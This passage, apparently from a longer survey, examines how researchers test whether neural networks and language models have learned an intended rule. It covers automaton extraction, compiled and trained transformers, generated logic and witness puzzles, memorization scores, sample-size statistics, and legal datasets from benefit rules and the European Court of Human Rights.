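4. If the automaton was wrong, the learning algorithm corrects it. If the grouping was too coarse, the method divides it further. The comparison then starts again.

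One network learned to recognise strings in a simple written format for email addresses. It classified every training and test string correctly, but the extraction soon found strings it accepted without an @ sign, which the format requires. Running these strings through the network confirmed that it made these mistakes itself and that the extraction had not introduced them. The extraction found mistakes that random test strings had missed because its search in step 2 looks for places where a simple description of the network fails.

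The extracted automaton is an approximation. Step 2 compares it with a simplified version of the network, so the method can stop while the automaton and the full network still differ on some strings. Some rules also cannot be expressed as a finite automaton. Checking brackets nested to any depth, for example, requires counting without limit, but a finite automaton can only count up to its number of states.

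### Networks whose computation is known

The intended rule determines the correct outputs but not the steps a network uses to compute them, so testing a method that examines internal activity requires a network whose steps are known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built such networks with *Tracr*, which translates a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. In one example, the network computes what fraction of the symbols so far are an "x". One layer marks every "x", and a later layer averages the marks. Because the researchers know where each intermediate result is stored, they can check whether an analysis method finds it.

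Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones because they store each intermediate result in a separate place. The researchers also used training to compress these results, which makes the networks more realistic, but they caution that a compressed network may no longer carry out the original program faithfully. If a method fails on a compiled network, it has a clear defect, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on trained networks.

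Trained networks can use steps that nobody would have written down. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is too large. The network instead represented each number as an angle on a circle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and combined the angles. It then scored each possible answer c by a sum of terms of the form

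cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is one of the frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would still score 0.998 (our own arithmetic), so the network needs several frequencies to separate the answers clearly.

The evidence for this account comes from intervention as well as observation. When the researchers removed the important frequencies from the network's activity, its performance collapsed, but when they removed the others, it did not get worse. Because they knew the rule, they could also derive what a correct calculation with angles would look like and compare the network's activity with that.

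The account holds for that network but not for every network that learns the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that changing the network's design can lead it to average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. Both procedures give the correct remainder, so neither network has learned the wrong rule, but an analyst who assumed that the second network worked like the first would explain it incorrectly.

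### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested, without examining a model's internal activity, whether it had learned the law behind its data. They generated planetary orbits from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A transformer trained on these orbits learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately.

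A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, so a model can predict its path accurately by continuing the curve, without using Newton's law or representing any force. The researchers therefore trained the model further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, using a small amount of data. If the model had organised what it knew around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the correct forces in new cases.

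The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the predictions followed. The search produced a physically meaningless formula instead of Newton's, and the formula changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned shortcuts specific to its prediction task.

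The test measures how a model extends its knowledge to a new task, so it could miss information about forces that the network has stored but that a little further training does not bring out. Such a model would still be of little use to someone who wanted to apply the law to a new problem. The experiment also depends on knowing the law in advance. The researchers could reject the recovered formulas as explanations of the orbits because they had used the law to generate those orbits.

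## Testing language models with generated rule problems

Bench-Capon trained his networks only on the pension cases he generated. A large language model, by contrast, has already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, which may include the rule, the type of puzzle or even the test questions with their answers. Researchers can also give it a rule through written instructions, called a prompt, without further training.

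### Three ways to meet a rule

A language model can meet the intended rule in three ways:

1. It learns the rule from training cases, like the networks in the legal experiments. Researchers call this fine-tuning if the model is already pretrained.
2. It infers the rule from examples in the prompt, or from feedback on its own attempts, while its weights stay the same.
3. It reads the rule in the prompt and only has to apply it.

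Only the first two test whether a model can learn a rule. In the third, the researchers tell the model the rule, so a failure reflects its ability to follow a rule.

Pretraining complicates these tests because the model may already know the rule. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiple-choice questions about US tax law, generated with random facts, names and numbers. The questions were new to the models, but the models could have been trained on the tax code. The researchers therefore compared prompts containing only the question with prompts that also included the relevant section of the law. Performance on the first kind depends on what the model remembers of the law, while the second kind tests whether it can apply a stated rule.

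### From a formal problem to a text

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generate puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. The prompt states the rule, which is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. Their program works in five steps:

1. It generates a structure. For example, B and C both attack A, and D attacks C.
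2. It computes the answer from the structure. Nobody attacks D, so D stands and C falls. Nobody attacks B either, so B stands and A falls. The answer is "no".
3. It turns each part of the structure into a sentence from a template.
4. It draws names and statements at random from lists of 474 names and 90 statements, and can also shuffle the sentences.
5. It makes harder problems by adding witnesses or chains of witnesses.

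The structure in step 1 might become this text: "Witness Ellie says that the mirror is broken. Witness Landry says that witness Ellie is lying. Witness Nikolas says that witness Ellie is lying. Witness Avani says that witness Nikolas is lying. Should it be believed that the mirror is broken?"

Two chains of accusers lead to Ellie. Landry's has length one, and Nikolas and Avani's has length two. The first witness is credible exactly when every chain leading to Ellie has an even length, so without Landry the answer would be "yes". The names and the mirror don't affect the correct answer, so a model whose answer changes with them is not following the rule.

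### The same logic, sampled in two ways

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to reason from training cases. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that takes in a text and outputs a label without writing out any steps. Each problem in their collection, SimpleLogic, lists facts about Alice and if-then rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and the model must decide whether a further statement about her follows.

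The if-then rules differ from problem to problem, but the procedure for applying them is always the same. That procedure is the intended rule that BERT has to learn. It starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every if-then rule whose conditions are all met, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and needs up to six steps of reasoning.

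The researchers first showed that BERT is capable of this. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one step of the procedure, and this version solved every problem in the collection. They then generated training data in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and if-then rules at random and computes which statements follow. The label-first method decides at random which statements are true, and then draws facts and if-then rules that agree with those decisions. Both methods can produce every problem in the collection. Each dataset had 560,000 problems, divided equally among the seven depths from 0 to 6, where depth is the number of reasoning steps required. The table shows accuracy in percent:

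| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-first | rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rule-first | label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| label-first | label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| label-first | rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| both | both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| both | label-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

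The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on how a program generated the problem, so a model that had learned the procedure would score about equally well on both kinds of data. Training on both kinds did not fix this, since a small change to the label-first method still lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55 percent.

BERT used the number of if-then rules as one cue, since problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Among the rule-first problems with 80 if-then rules, 92.7 percent had that answer. The researchers removed this cue for problems with up to 80 rules by discarding surplus problems with the more common answer. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on label-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3 to 68.1 percent, still far below the 99 percent that label-first training achieved.

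Other cues remained because balancing the answers for one property does not balance them for the rest. The number of facts and the average number of conditions in an if-then rule also predict the answer, and combinations of properties predict it better than either of these alone. The answer is true in 90.8 percent of the rule-first problems with 15 facts. The share rises to 97.5 percent among those that also have a certain average number of conditions per rule, and to 99.1 percent among those that meet both criteria and, in addition, have exactly 58 if-then rules.

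Balancing such a group means keeping every problem with the rarer answer and an equal number with the other answer. To end up with as many problems as before, the program must generate 1/(2r) times that number, where r is the share of problems with the rarer answer (our own formula, which reproduces the published figures). This factor is about 5.5, 20 and 56 for the three groups. Each further cue makes the number of problems to generate several times larger.

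### Checking each written step

BERT's answers are single labels, so researchers can only infer its procedure from its mistakes. Later models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset designed so that a program can check this reasoning. The prompt states all the rules, so the dataset tests whether a model can apply them.

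Their program generates a small hierarchy of categories, derives a proof from it, and translates both into simple English. Most of the categories have invented names such as "wumpus", so the model cannot rely on facts about real animals from its training data. Because the English uses a simple grammar, a second program can translate the model's sentences back into logic and check whether each one follows from the earlier ones.

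Suppose the text says that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are mammals and that no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous. The program would classify possible steps like this:

| The model writes | Classification |
|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore. | valid, and part of the expected proof |
| Fae is not herbivorous. (straight after "Fae is a cat") | valid, but skips a step |
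| Every cat is a mammal. | valid, but needs a kind of inference that the expected proofs don't use |
| Fae is a mammal. | valid, but misleading, because it doesn't help to reach the goal |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid |

In September 2022, Saparov and He tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 48 experiments with 400 questions each. Each prompt began with eight solved examples. Only the largest version of InstructGPT did better than chance. In the hardest experiments with invented categories, about 93 percent of its proof steps were valid uses of the kind of inference shown in the examples. Its proofs usually first went wrong at a valid but misleading step, and it often failed to return to a correct proof afterward. When a proof needed five steps and the text gave the rules in the reverse of the order needed, accuracy fell to chance.

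The same model did much better with real categories and true statements, and going from three steps to five did not lower its accuracy. It could skip steps because it had already learned the facts. A test that used only real animals would therefore have overestimated how well the model reasons from a given text.

The result also depends on which proofs count as correct. When every step had to match the expected kind exactly, proof accuracy was barely related to answer accuracy. When the program also accepted skipped steps and other valid inferences, the two agreed well, and Saparov and He concluded that the final answer was a reasonable measure of reasoning here. This may not hold elsewhere. Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, describes an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which ChatGPT did rather well at yes-or-no conclusions about legal scenarios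 but reasoned poorly. Prakken also warns that written answers are ambiguous, so scoring them can be subjective. Saparov and He could avoid this subjectivity only because their sentences were simple enough for a program to translate.

### Memory and reasoning in knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured how far models rely on remembered puzzles. In their puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ben says "Ann and I are both knaves", he must be a knave, since a knight could not truthfully say it. His statement is then false, so Ann is a knight. In general, a solution has to satisfy

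(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇔ Sₙ),

where Bᵢ means that person i is a knight, Sᵢ is what that person says, and ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false.

Their program generates puzzles, solves them, and makes altered versions. Some alterations replace all or part of a statement so that the solution changes, while others only change the wording. The researchers then calculate a memorization score:

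accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change).

If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 but only 60 of those 90 after the change, it scores 0.90 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30 (our own example). A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high.

Models that have not been fine-tuned must apply a stated rule. Of the 17 models tested, 16 solved at most 70 percent of the two-person puzzles and at most 11 percent of the eight-person puzzles. The other model, OpenAI's o1, reasons at length before answering and solved 86 percent of the eight-person puzzles.

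To test learning from training cases, the researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles, and memorization scores reached about 50 percent on eight-person puzzles. But fine-tuning on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on other sizes, which memorizing particular puzzles can't explain. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent of new ones, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256 (our arithmetic). Memorization and reasoning improved together, so a model with a high memorization score may still have learned something general.

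The fine-tuned models scored almost zero when the text reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Guessing would do better, solving one in eight of the three-person puzzles. Every knight's statement is false in a correct solution to a reversed puzzle, so that solution can't be correct under the usual meaning. A model that uses the usual meaning therefore gets every reversed puzzle wrong, however well it reasons. This argument and the figure for guessing are ours. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition.

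Newer models may also have trained on this type of puzzle. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses puzzles with three to seven people for reinforcement learning. A model can't recall the answers to new puzzles, but it can still recognise the type. A high score then shows that the model can solve this type of puzzle, but a researcher needs another type or a changed rule to test whether the skill extends further.

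### Witnesses who accuse each other

Steging and colleagues used their witness puzzles to test models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were current in January 2025. One set contains 2,500 puzzles with a single chain of 1 to 25 witnesses. The other covers all 508 structures with up to 15 witnesses and any number of chains, with five texts for each. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for the second set, the correlation between answers and labels, again out of 100:

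| Model | Single chain: accuracy | All structures: accuracy | Correlation | Shuffled: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constant-answer baseline* | *52.0* | *91.1* | *0* | *91.1* | *0* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4 | 74.6 | 21.1 | 83.4 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 51.8 | 24.2 | 75.4 | 32.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 64.6 | 46.5 | 13.6 | 75.8 | 19.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 60.3 | 58.5 | 17.1 | 79.1 | 17.5 |
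| Claude-3.5-haiku | 58.8 | 33.6 | 9.9 | 61.8 | 7.0 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 77.3 | 86.8 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 32.3 |

In the second set, the answer is "no" for 91 percent of the puzzles, and every model scored below the constant-answer baseline. Their usual mistake was to believe the first witness. We calculate that GPT-4o wrongly did so in 52 percent of the puzzles where the answer was "no", and Claude-3.5-sonnet in 12 percent. (In the published results for both unshuffled sets, the headings "recall" and "precision" must be swapped, because the accuracy figures fit only that way round.)

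Shuffling the sentences shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Claude-3.5-sonnet's accuracy rose by three points, but the share of "yes" puzzles it solved fell from 79 to 35 percent. GPT-4o improved, probably because it tends to start from the first witness in the text and work downwards, and shuffling often changed which witness came first.

A seventh model, o1-preview, solved all 75 single-chain puzzles it was tested on. It sometimes identified that the answer is "yes" whenever the number of witnesses is odd. This shortcut always works for a single chain, but by our own calculation it would score only 50.8 percent on the full set of structures, so the single-chain puzzles can't show whether a model follows the accusations or counts the witnesses. On 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude-3.5-sonnet got wrong, o1-preview scored 91.6 percent.

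The wording of the prompt could explain some of the mistakes. If Bob accuses Alice of lying and Charlie accuses Bob, the intended rule makes Alice credible again. But the prompt's instruction is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying, and Bob has testified that Alice is. A model that applied this instruction literally would believe only witnesses whom nobody accuses. It would score 91.3 percent on the full set of structures (by our own calculation), better than all six models in the table.

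The ambiguity can't explain most of the errors, because a literal reader would believe too few witnesses and the models usually believed too many. GPT-4o-mini, for example, believed Alice when only Bob had accused her, on the grounds that nothing supported Bob's accusation. Both readings of the rule forbid this. A literal reading may have contributed to Claude-3.5-sonnet's missed "yes" answers after shuffling. A clearer instruction would be to believe a witness unless another *believable* witness says that they are lying.

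### Finding a hidden rule

Several studies from 2026 test whether current models can infer a rule they have not been told. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. The model draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths count as solutions. After a wrong path, it is shown which cells broke a rule, but not what the rule is. It receives the grid as text and cannot run code.

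To make sure the levels distinguish the intended rule from wrong candidates, the researchers listed such candidates for each rule and checked that each one conflicted with the stored solution to at least one level. A program also generated two independent versions of each new rule from the same description and compared them on every possible path across its test grids. The researchers discarded 97 percent of the generated levels because they had too many solutions or could be solved by random play.

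The best of 18 models, Anthropic's Fable-5, solved 24 percent of the levels in 17 private games of 20 levels each. Anthropic's Opus-5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came within about a percentage point of that, and the weakest model solved 3 percent. These scores are lower than the models' success rates on the levels they reached, because a game ends at the first failed level and all later levels count as unsolved. By our calculation, a model with an 83 percent chance of solving each level it reached would average about 24 percent.

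Ning and colleagues then gave two models the rules of eight other games. They scored each model on how efficiently it solved the first five levels compared with people, giving a quarter of the credit if it needed twice as many actions. With the rules, Opus-5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved all five levels every time. The score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. The comparison showed that the models' low scores without the rules had different causes. Opus-5 had mainly struggled to find the rules, whereas the smaller model could not use them even when it had them.

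A model can also miss a hidden rule by choosing uninformative tests. In a classic psychology experiment, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and propose other triples to find out what it is. Many suspect "even numbers increasing by two" and try 8, 10, 12. This triple fits both their guess and the actual rule, which is any increasing sequence. If the suspected rule is narrower than the real one, only a triple that breaks the suspected rule can reveal the mistake.

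*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the original experiment with categories, because models have very likely read about that experiment. For example, a model might see three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". Over 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, finding the rule in 75 percent. The best model without extended reasoning found it in 41 percent. Models that mostly proposed examples they expected to fit did worse, with a correlation of −0.78 between this tendency and success.

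One weakness of the design is that a second copy of the same model, rather than a program, judged whether the examples fitted the rule. This copy made mistakes. The researchers found no clear effect of the mistakes on success, but they checked only one test and one guess from each game.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as having found a rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) measures whether a model can describe the rule and how efficiently it acts on the rule. A language model grades the descriptions from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed with those of two human graders about as well as the two humans' grades agreed with each other.

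A model may also reach the right answer by relying more on prior knowledge than on the examples. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can infer a grammatical feature of a language from sample text. When models could not recognise the language, they guessed whatever is most common among the world's languages. That guess would often be right for a typical language, so results on unusual languages are more informative. Encoding the text with a cipher that keeps the original alphabet may not prevent recognition, because accents and other marks can still identify the language.

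### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Changing a well-known puzzle so that it has a different answer can show whether a model is following the text or repeating an answer it remembers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently repeating the old solution.

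Models may also fail an altered puzzle because it is hard. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rules this out by making 97 known puzzles trivial while keeping the text similar. All the models it tested did better on the original puzzles than on the trivial ones. It also moves some of the trivial puzzles to a new setting with the same logic. If a model solves a puzzle there but not in the familiar wording, it fails because it remembers the original text, not because it can't reason about the problem.

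The form of a question can mislead a model. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models plain questions phrased like riddles, and the models answered about half of them as if they contained a trick. This resembles the reversed knights and knaves puzzles, where the prompt also changed something familiar and the models answered as if nothing had changed.

### Misunderstood instructions, long answers and code

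A model that fails to apply a stated rule may have misunderstood how the prompt expresses it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) checks for this before testing whether models can follow altered rules of a programming language. The models matched each formal rule to its description in plain English, and vice versa, with five options each time. Most did this almost perfectly, so the notation is unlikely to have caused their later failures. Such a check takes little effort and would have improved the witness puzzles. For example, models could have been asked about three witnesses in a chain and told to explain how they read the rule.

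Some problems require very long answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and each further disc roughly doubles the number. A model can therefore run out of space for its answer even if it has learned the method. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models failed at about the same number of discs whether or not the prompt included the method, and presents this as evidence that they cannot reliably follow steps. I don't find this evidence convincing, because giving a model the method does not shorten the list of moves. Better evidence is that models sometimes made their first wrong move earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one, which a lack of space does not easily explain. Running out of space is less of a concern with the witness puzzles, which only require "yes" or "no" after any reasoning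 the model writes.

Success can also mislead if the model is allowed to write and run code. A short program can solve an eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle by trying all 256 combinations, so the model only has to translate the puzzle into code. That is fine for someone who just wants correct answers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can carry out the deductions has to forbid code or count those solutions separately. Ning and colleagues' main comparison allows no code, and a further one includes a version of the score that excludes levels where code computed the winning moves.

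### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model can write a correct derivation but reach its answer in another way. The knights-and-knaves experiments give some reason to suspect this, because GPT-4o-mini didn't need training on correct derivations to solve many of the puzzles. It learned to solve them when fine-tuned on answers alone. Fine-tuning it on derivations with their steps in random order also improved its accuracy on new puzzles, though less than fine-tuning on correct derivations did.

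Saparov and He found that correct answers and acceptable proofs tended to occur together in their experiments, but this would also happen if the model found the answer first and then wrote a proof to match. To test whether the answer depends on the steps, a researcher could change one step, let the model continue from there, and see whether its answer changes accordingly. In the example about Fae, replacing "Fae is a carnivore" with a false statement should affect the conclusion if the model relies on that step.

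Whether the model has learned the intended rule matters less when a program has checked every step of a derivation against the written rules, because the conclusion then follows from those rules no matter how the model found it. The checked derivation justifies that one answer but doesn't show how the model will handle the next puzzle.

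## What a pass or a failure establishes

One wrong answer proves that a model does not compute the intended rule, as long as the label is correct. Proving that it does compute the rule requires a right answer on every possible case, and most domains have too many cases to test. A pass therefore usually supports a weaker conclusion, and how weak depends on how researchers chose the test cases.

### No mistakes on a complete dataset

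A network that correctly labels all 1,024 tort law cases computes the intended rule on that domain. A lookup table would pass too, so the result does not show that the network could have learned the rule from fewer cases.

The proof also covers only the 1,024 inputs in the domain. A user unsure whether some conduct was improper might set vun to 0.5, and the network would still return an answer. The written rule has no label for that input, and correct answers on the 1,024 don't show what the network will return for it.

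This gap is wider for language models because they read texts, and many different texts can describe the same structure. The witness puzzles of Steging and colleagues cover every structure with up to 15 witnesses, but include only five texts for each. A model that solved every puzzle would have been tested on all of those structures but on only a tiny sample of the texts that could describe them. If the model can also give different answers to the same prompt, one correct answer doesn't show that it would answer that prompt correctly every time.

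Passing a condition test for every part of the welfare benefit rule also does not prove that a model has learned the rule, because no case in those tests breaks two conditions at once.

### No mistakes in a sample

When a domain is too large to list, the researcher can estimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose it is wrong on a fraction p of the cases that a generator produces. The chance that n independently drawn cases contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when

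p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. A flawless run on 2,000 cases therefore limits the error rate to about 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true error rate were higher, fewer than one such run in twenty would be flawless. A single mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two mistakes raise it to about 6.3/n. (The derivation and all the figures in this part are our own arithmetic.)

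The limit holds only for cases from the same generator, in the same mix. A model that ignores pensionable age altogether is wrong on 0.059 percent of the cases in a balanced multiple-failure set. It would get through 2,000 of them without a mistake 31 percent of the time, yet it is wrong about every claimant who fails on age alone. The table shows how many flawless cases a researcher needs to rule out such a model with 95 percent confidence:

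| Conditions the model ignores | Multiple-failure cases needed | Single-failure cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pensionable age | 5,100 | 35 |
| Distance | 6,700 | 35 |
| Both | 1,300 | 17 |

The cases also have to be independent. The 40,000 cases in the age test set repeat only 40 combinations of age and gender, so a pass doesn't show that the error rate is below one in 13,000, as it would with 40,000 independent cases.

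Choosing among models causes a similar problem. If a researcher tests 20 networks that each have an error rate of exactly 3/n, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes is 64 percent. The chosen network needs to be tested on new data before anyone applies the formula to it.

### What a failed condition says about the network

When a network fails the distance test, one might conclude that networks of this kind cannot represent the condition. For the benefit, a short construction shows that they can. Let "male" and "in" be 1 or 0, and let each hidden node output 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise:

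| Condition | Sum in the hidden node |
|---|---|
| Pensionable age | Age − 5 × male − 59.5 |
| Contributions | Con1 + Con2 + Con3 + Con4 + Con5 − 3.5 |
| Spouse | Spouse − 0.5 |
| Not absent | 0.5 − Absent |
| Capital | 2,999.5 − Resources |
| Distance, in-patients | 101 × in − Distance − 51.5 |
| Distance, out-patients | Distance − 101 × in − 49.5 |

The last two nodes never output 1 together. The seven outputs therefore add up to 6 if the claimant meets all six conditions, and to 5 or less otherwise, so the output node only has to check whether the total exceeds 5.5. The noise features get a weight of zero. Steging and colleagues used nodes with a smooth S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which comes as close to these sharp steps as one likes if the weights are large enough. Bench-Capon's smallest network had 12 hidden nodes, five more than this construction needs. (The construction is our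 own.)

The networks missed the distance condition because of their training, not their architecture, since networks of the same shapes learned most of it from 50,000 single-failure cases. A failed test establishes that a particular learner, with the data and settings used, missed the condition.

Finding the cause of a failure requires changing one thing at a time. Bench-Capon's 1993 network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 percent after single-failure training, while networks of the same shape, trained with a modern procedure, mostly succeeded in 2021. But as Steging and colleagues note, the 1993 paper leaves out the learning rate, the activation function and the training method, so nobody can now tell which difference mattered.

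A failure can also be real but harmless. In the tort data, a network might err only on cases in which an act caused damage that nobody suffered. It would not compute the intended rule, but the error would have no practical effect because no such case would come before a court.

### Which mix of cases is realistic

Networks trained on multiple-failure sets missed conditions that networks trained on single-failure sets largely learned. Networks trained on real claims could also miss conditions if those claims resemble the multiple-failure sets, and the researchers have given different answers about whether they do.

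Bench-Capon expected refused claimants to fail narrowly on one or two conditions, because people seldom claim a benefit they have no chance of getting. In their paper on SHAP and LIME, Steging and colleagues instead call multiple-failure sets the most realistic, because the researcher controls very little of the distribution, "just as in non-artificial datasets". Yet in their main report on the experiments, they write that officials typically deny a benefit because of a single condition. In 2023, Steging and colleagues, now including Bench-Capon, conceded that giving every condition an equal share of the failures might not be realistic.

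The argument from lack of control is the weaker one. The researcher still decides to draw capital evenly between £0 and £10,000, independently of age. Nobody controls who applies for a real benefit, but the applicants select themselves, and random draws don't reproduce that self-selection.

Bench-Capon's argument assumes, as he admitted, that claimants roughly understand the conditions. They probably understand some conditions better than others. A woman knows her age and whether the patient is her husband, but she may not know that the spouse of an out-patient has to live at least 50 miles from the hospital. If so, claimants who fail only one condition would mostly fail an obscure one.

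A sample of refused claims would largely settle the question. The researcher would have to check each claim against all six conditions, because an official who finds one reason to refuse can stop looking, and the file may then show one failure for a claimant who had four. With 400 claims, the researcher could estimate how many failed only one condition, as a share of the total, to within about five percentage points. The same files would show how close the claimants came to the limits on age, capital and distance.

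The answer need not favour either set entirely. Suppose 10 percent of refused claimants fail on exactly one condition, spread evenly over the six, and the rest look like a multiple-failure set. A model that ignores age and distance would then score 98.1 percent on balanced data instead of 99.77. If half of them fail on exactly one condition, it would score 91.5 percent. (The figures in this paragraph and the previous one are our own arithmetic.)

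The right mix also depends on what the model is for. If an authority used it to search a population register for people who qualify, the people it assessed would not have chosen to apply, and most of those it had to reject would fail several conditions.

### Unsettled boundaries

Bench-Capon got similar results with blurred conditions. This only partly answers the objection that his problem is not really open-textured, because somebody still wrote down the blurred boundary.

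Suppose the 50-mile limit for in-patients is replaced by a chance of acceptance that falls evenly from 100 percent at 40 miles to zero at 60, and the chance for out-patients rises in the same way. No model can do better than to put the boundary at 50 miles, which gives the right label in about 95 percent of the cases in a distance test (our own arithmetic). A researcher who wrote the blurred rule can calculate this maximum, and can therefore tell that a model scoring 94 percent has learned nearly everything there was to learn.

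Nobody can calculate such a ceiling for "a reasonable distance" in a statute that courts have not yet interpreted. Prakken describes two ways in which law goes beyond applying a written rule. The rule's conditions are often vague, so lawyers argue from earlier cases about whether a new case meets them. And because legislators cannot foresee everything, those who apply a rule sometimes have to make an exception. In both situations, the court decides a question that the law had left open. A generated dataset, blurred or not, can test whether a learner finds an existing boundary, but not whether it would extend a legal concept sensibly where no boundary exists yet.

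Tests of language models often avoid the problem too. According to Prakken, the six main tasks in LegalBench, Guha and colleagues' collection of legal reasoning problems, contain only clear cases with objectively correct answers.

### Real judgments on human rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and researchers often use its judgments to test models that predict legal outcomes. Two studies from 2026 show how much harder it is to judge a rationale without a written rule.

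Even the labels can be unreliable. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked an earlier collection that listed 5,263 cases as non-violations. Only 1,143 of them were actually non-violations (our sum of the published counts). In most of the others, the Court had declared the application inadmissible and never decided whether there was a violation.

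They compiled a new collection and used a balanced selection of 3,146 cases to train and test LEGAL-BERT, a language model pretrained on legal texts. It reached an F1 of 0.77. They then took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the words that the classifier's answer depended on. A legal expert who saw only the extracts judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. The MaRC extracts failed on both counts in seven of the ten cases, and the ISR extracts did so in nine. Many extracts were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an".

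The classifier's rationale may be unsound, or the methods may have extracted the wrong words. MaRC did far better than a random choice of words on two measures of how much the classifier's output depends on the extracts. This suggests that the problem is the classifier's rationale. But when Namazov and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words and retrained the classifier in a further test, neither method did best. If they had known the rule, they could have run condition tests without relying on extracts.

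The title refers to experts disagreeing with the extraction methods, and the study contains little evidence on whether experts disagree with one another. Only one expert marked the passages that a person would rely on, so there was no second selection to compare. In a preparatory round, several experts judged 329 extracts from five cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. But by majority vote the experts rejected 308 of the 329 extracts, so they agreed mostly on what does not count as a reason.

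Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, examined written reasoning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases about freedom of expression and asked it for a reasoned decision. The Court approaches such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the freedom, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt did not mention these steps, another included an expert's description of them, and for a third the model first worked them out from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared the answers for 22 cases with the Court's own reasoning:

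| Prompt | Same decision as the Court | Thoroughness of the steps (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 82% | 3.95 |
| Expert's steps | 77% | 4.45 |
| Steps from the guide | 77% | 4.22 |
| *Always answering "violation"* | *77%* | – |

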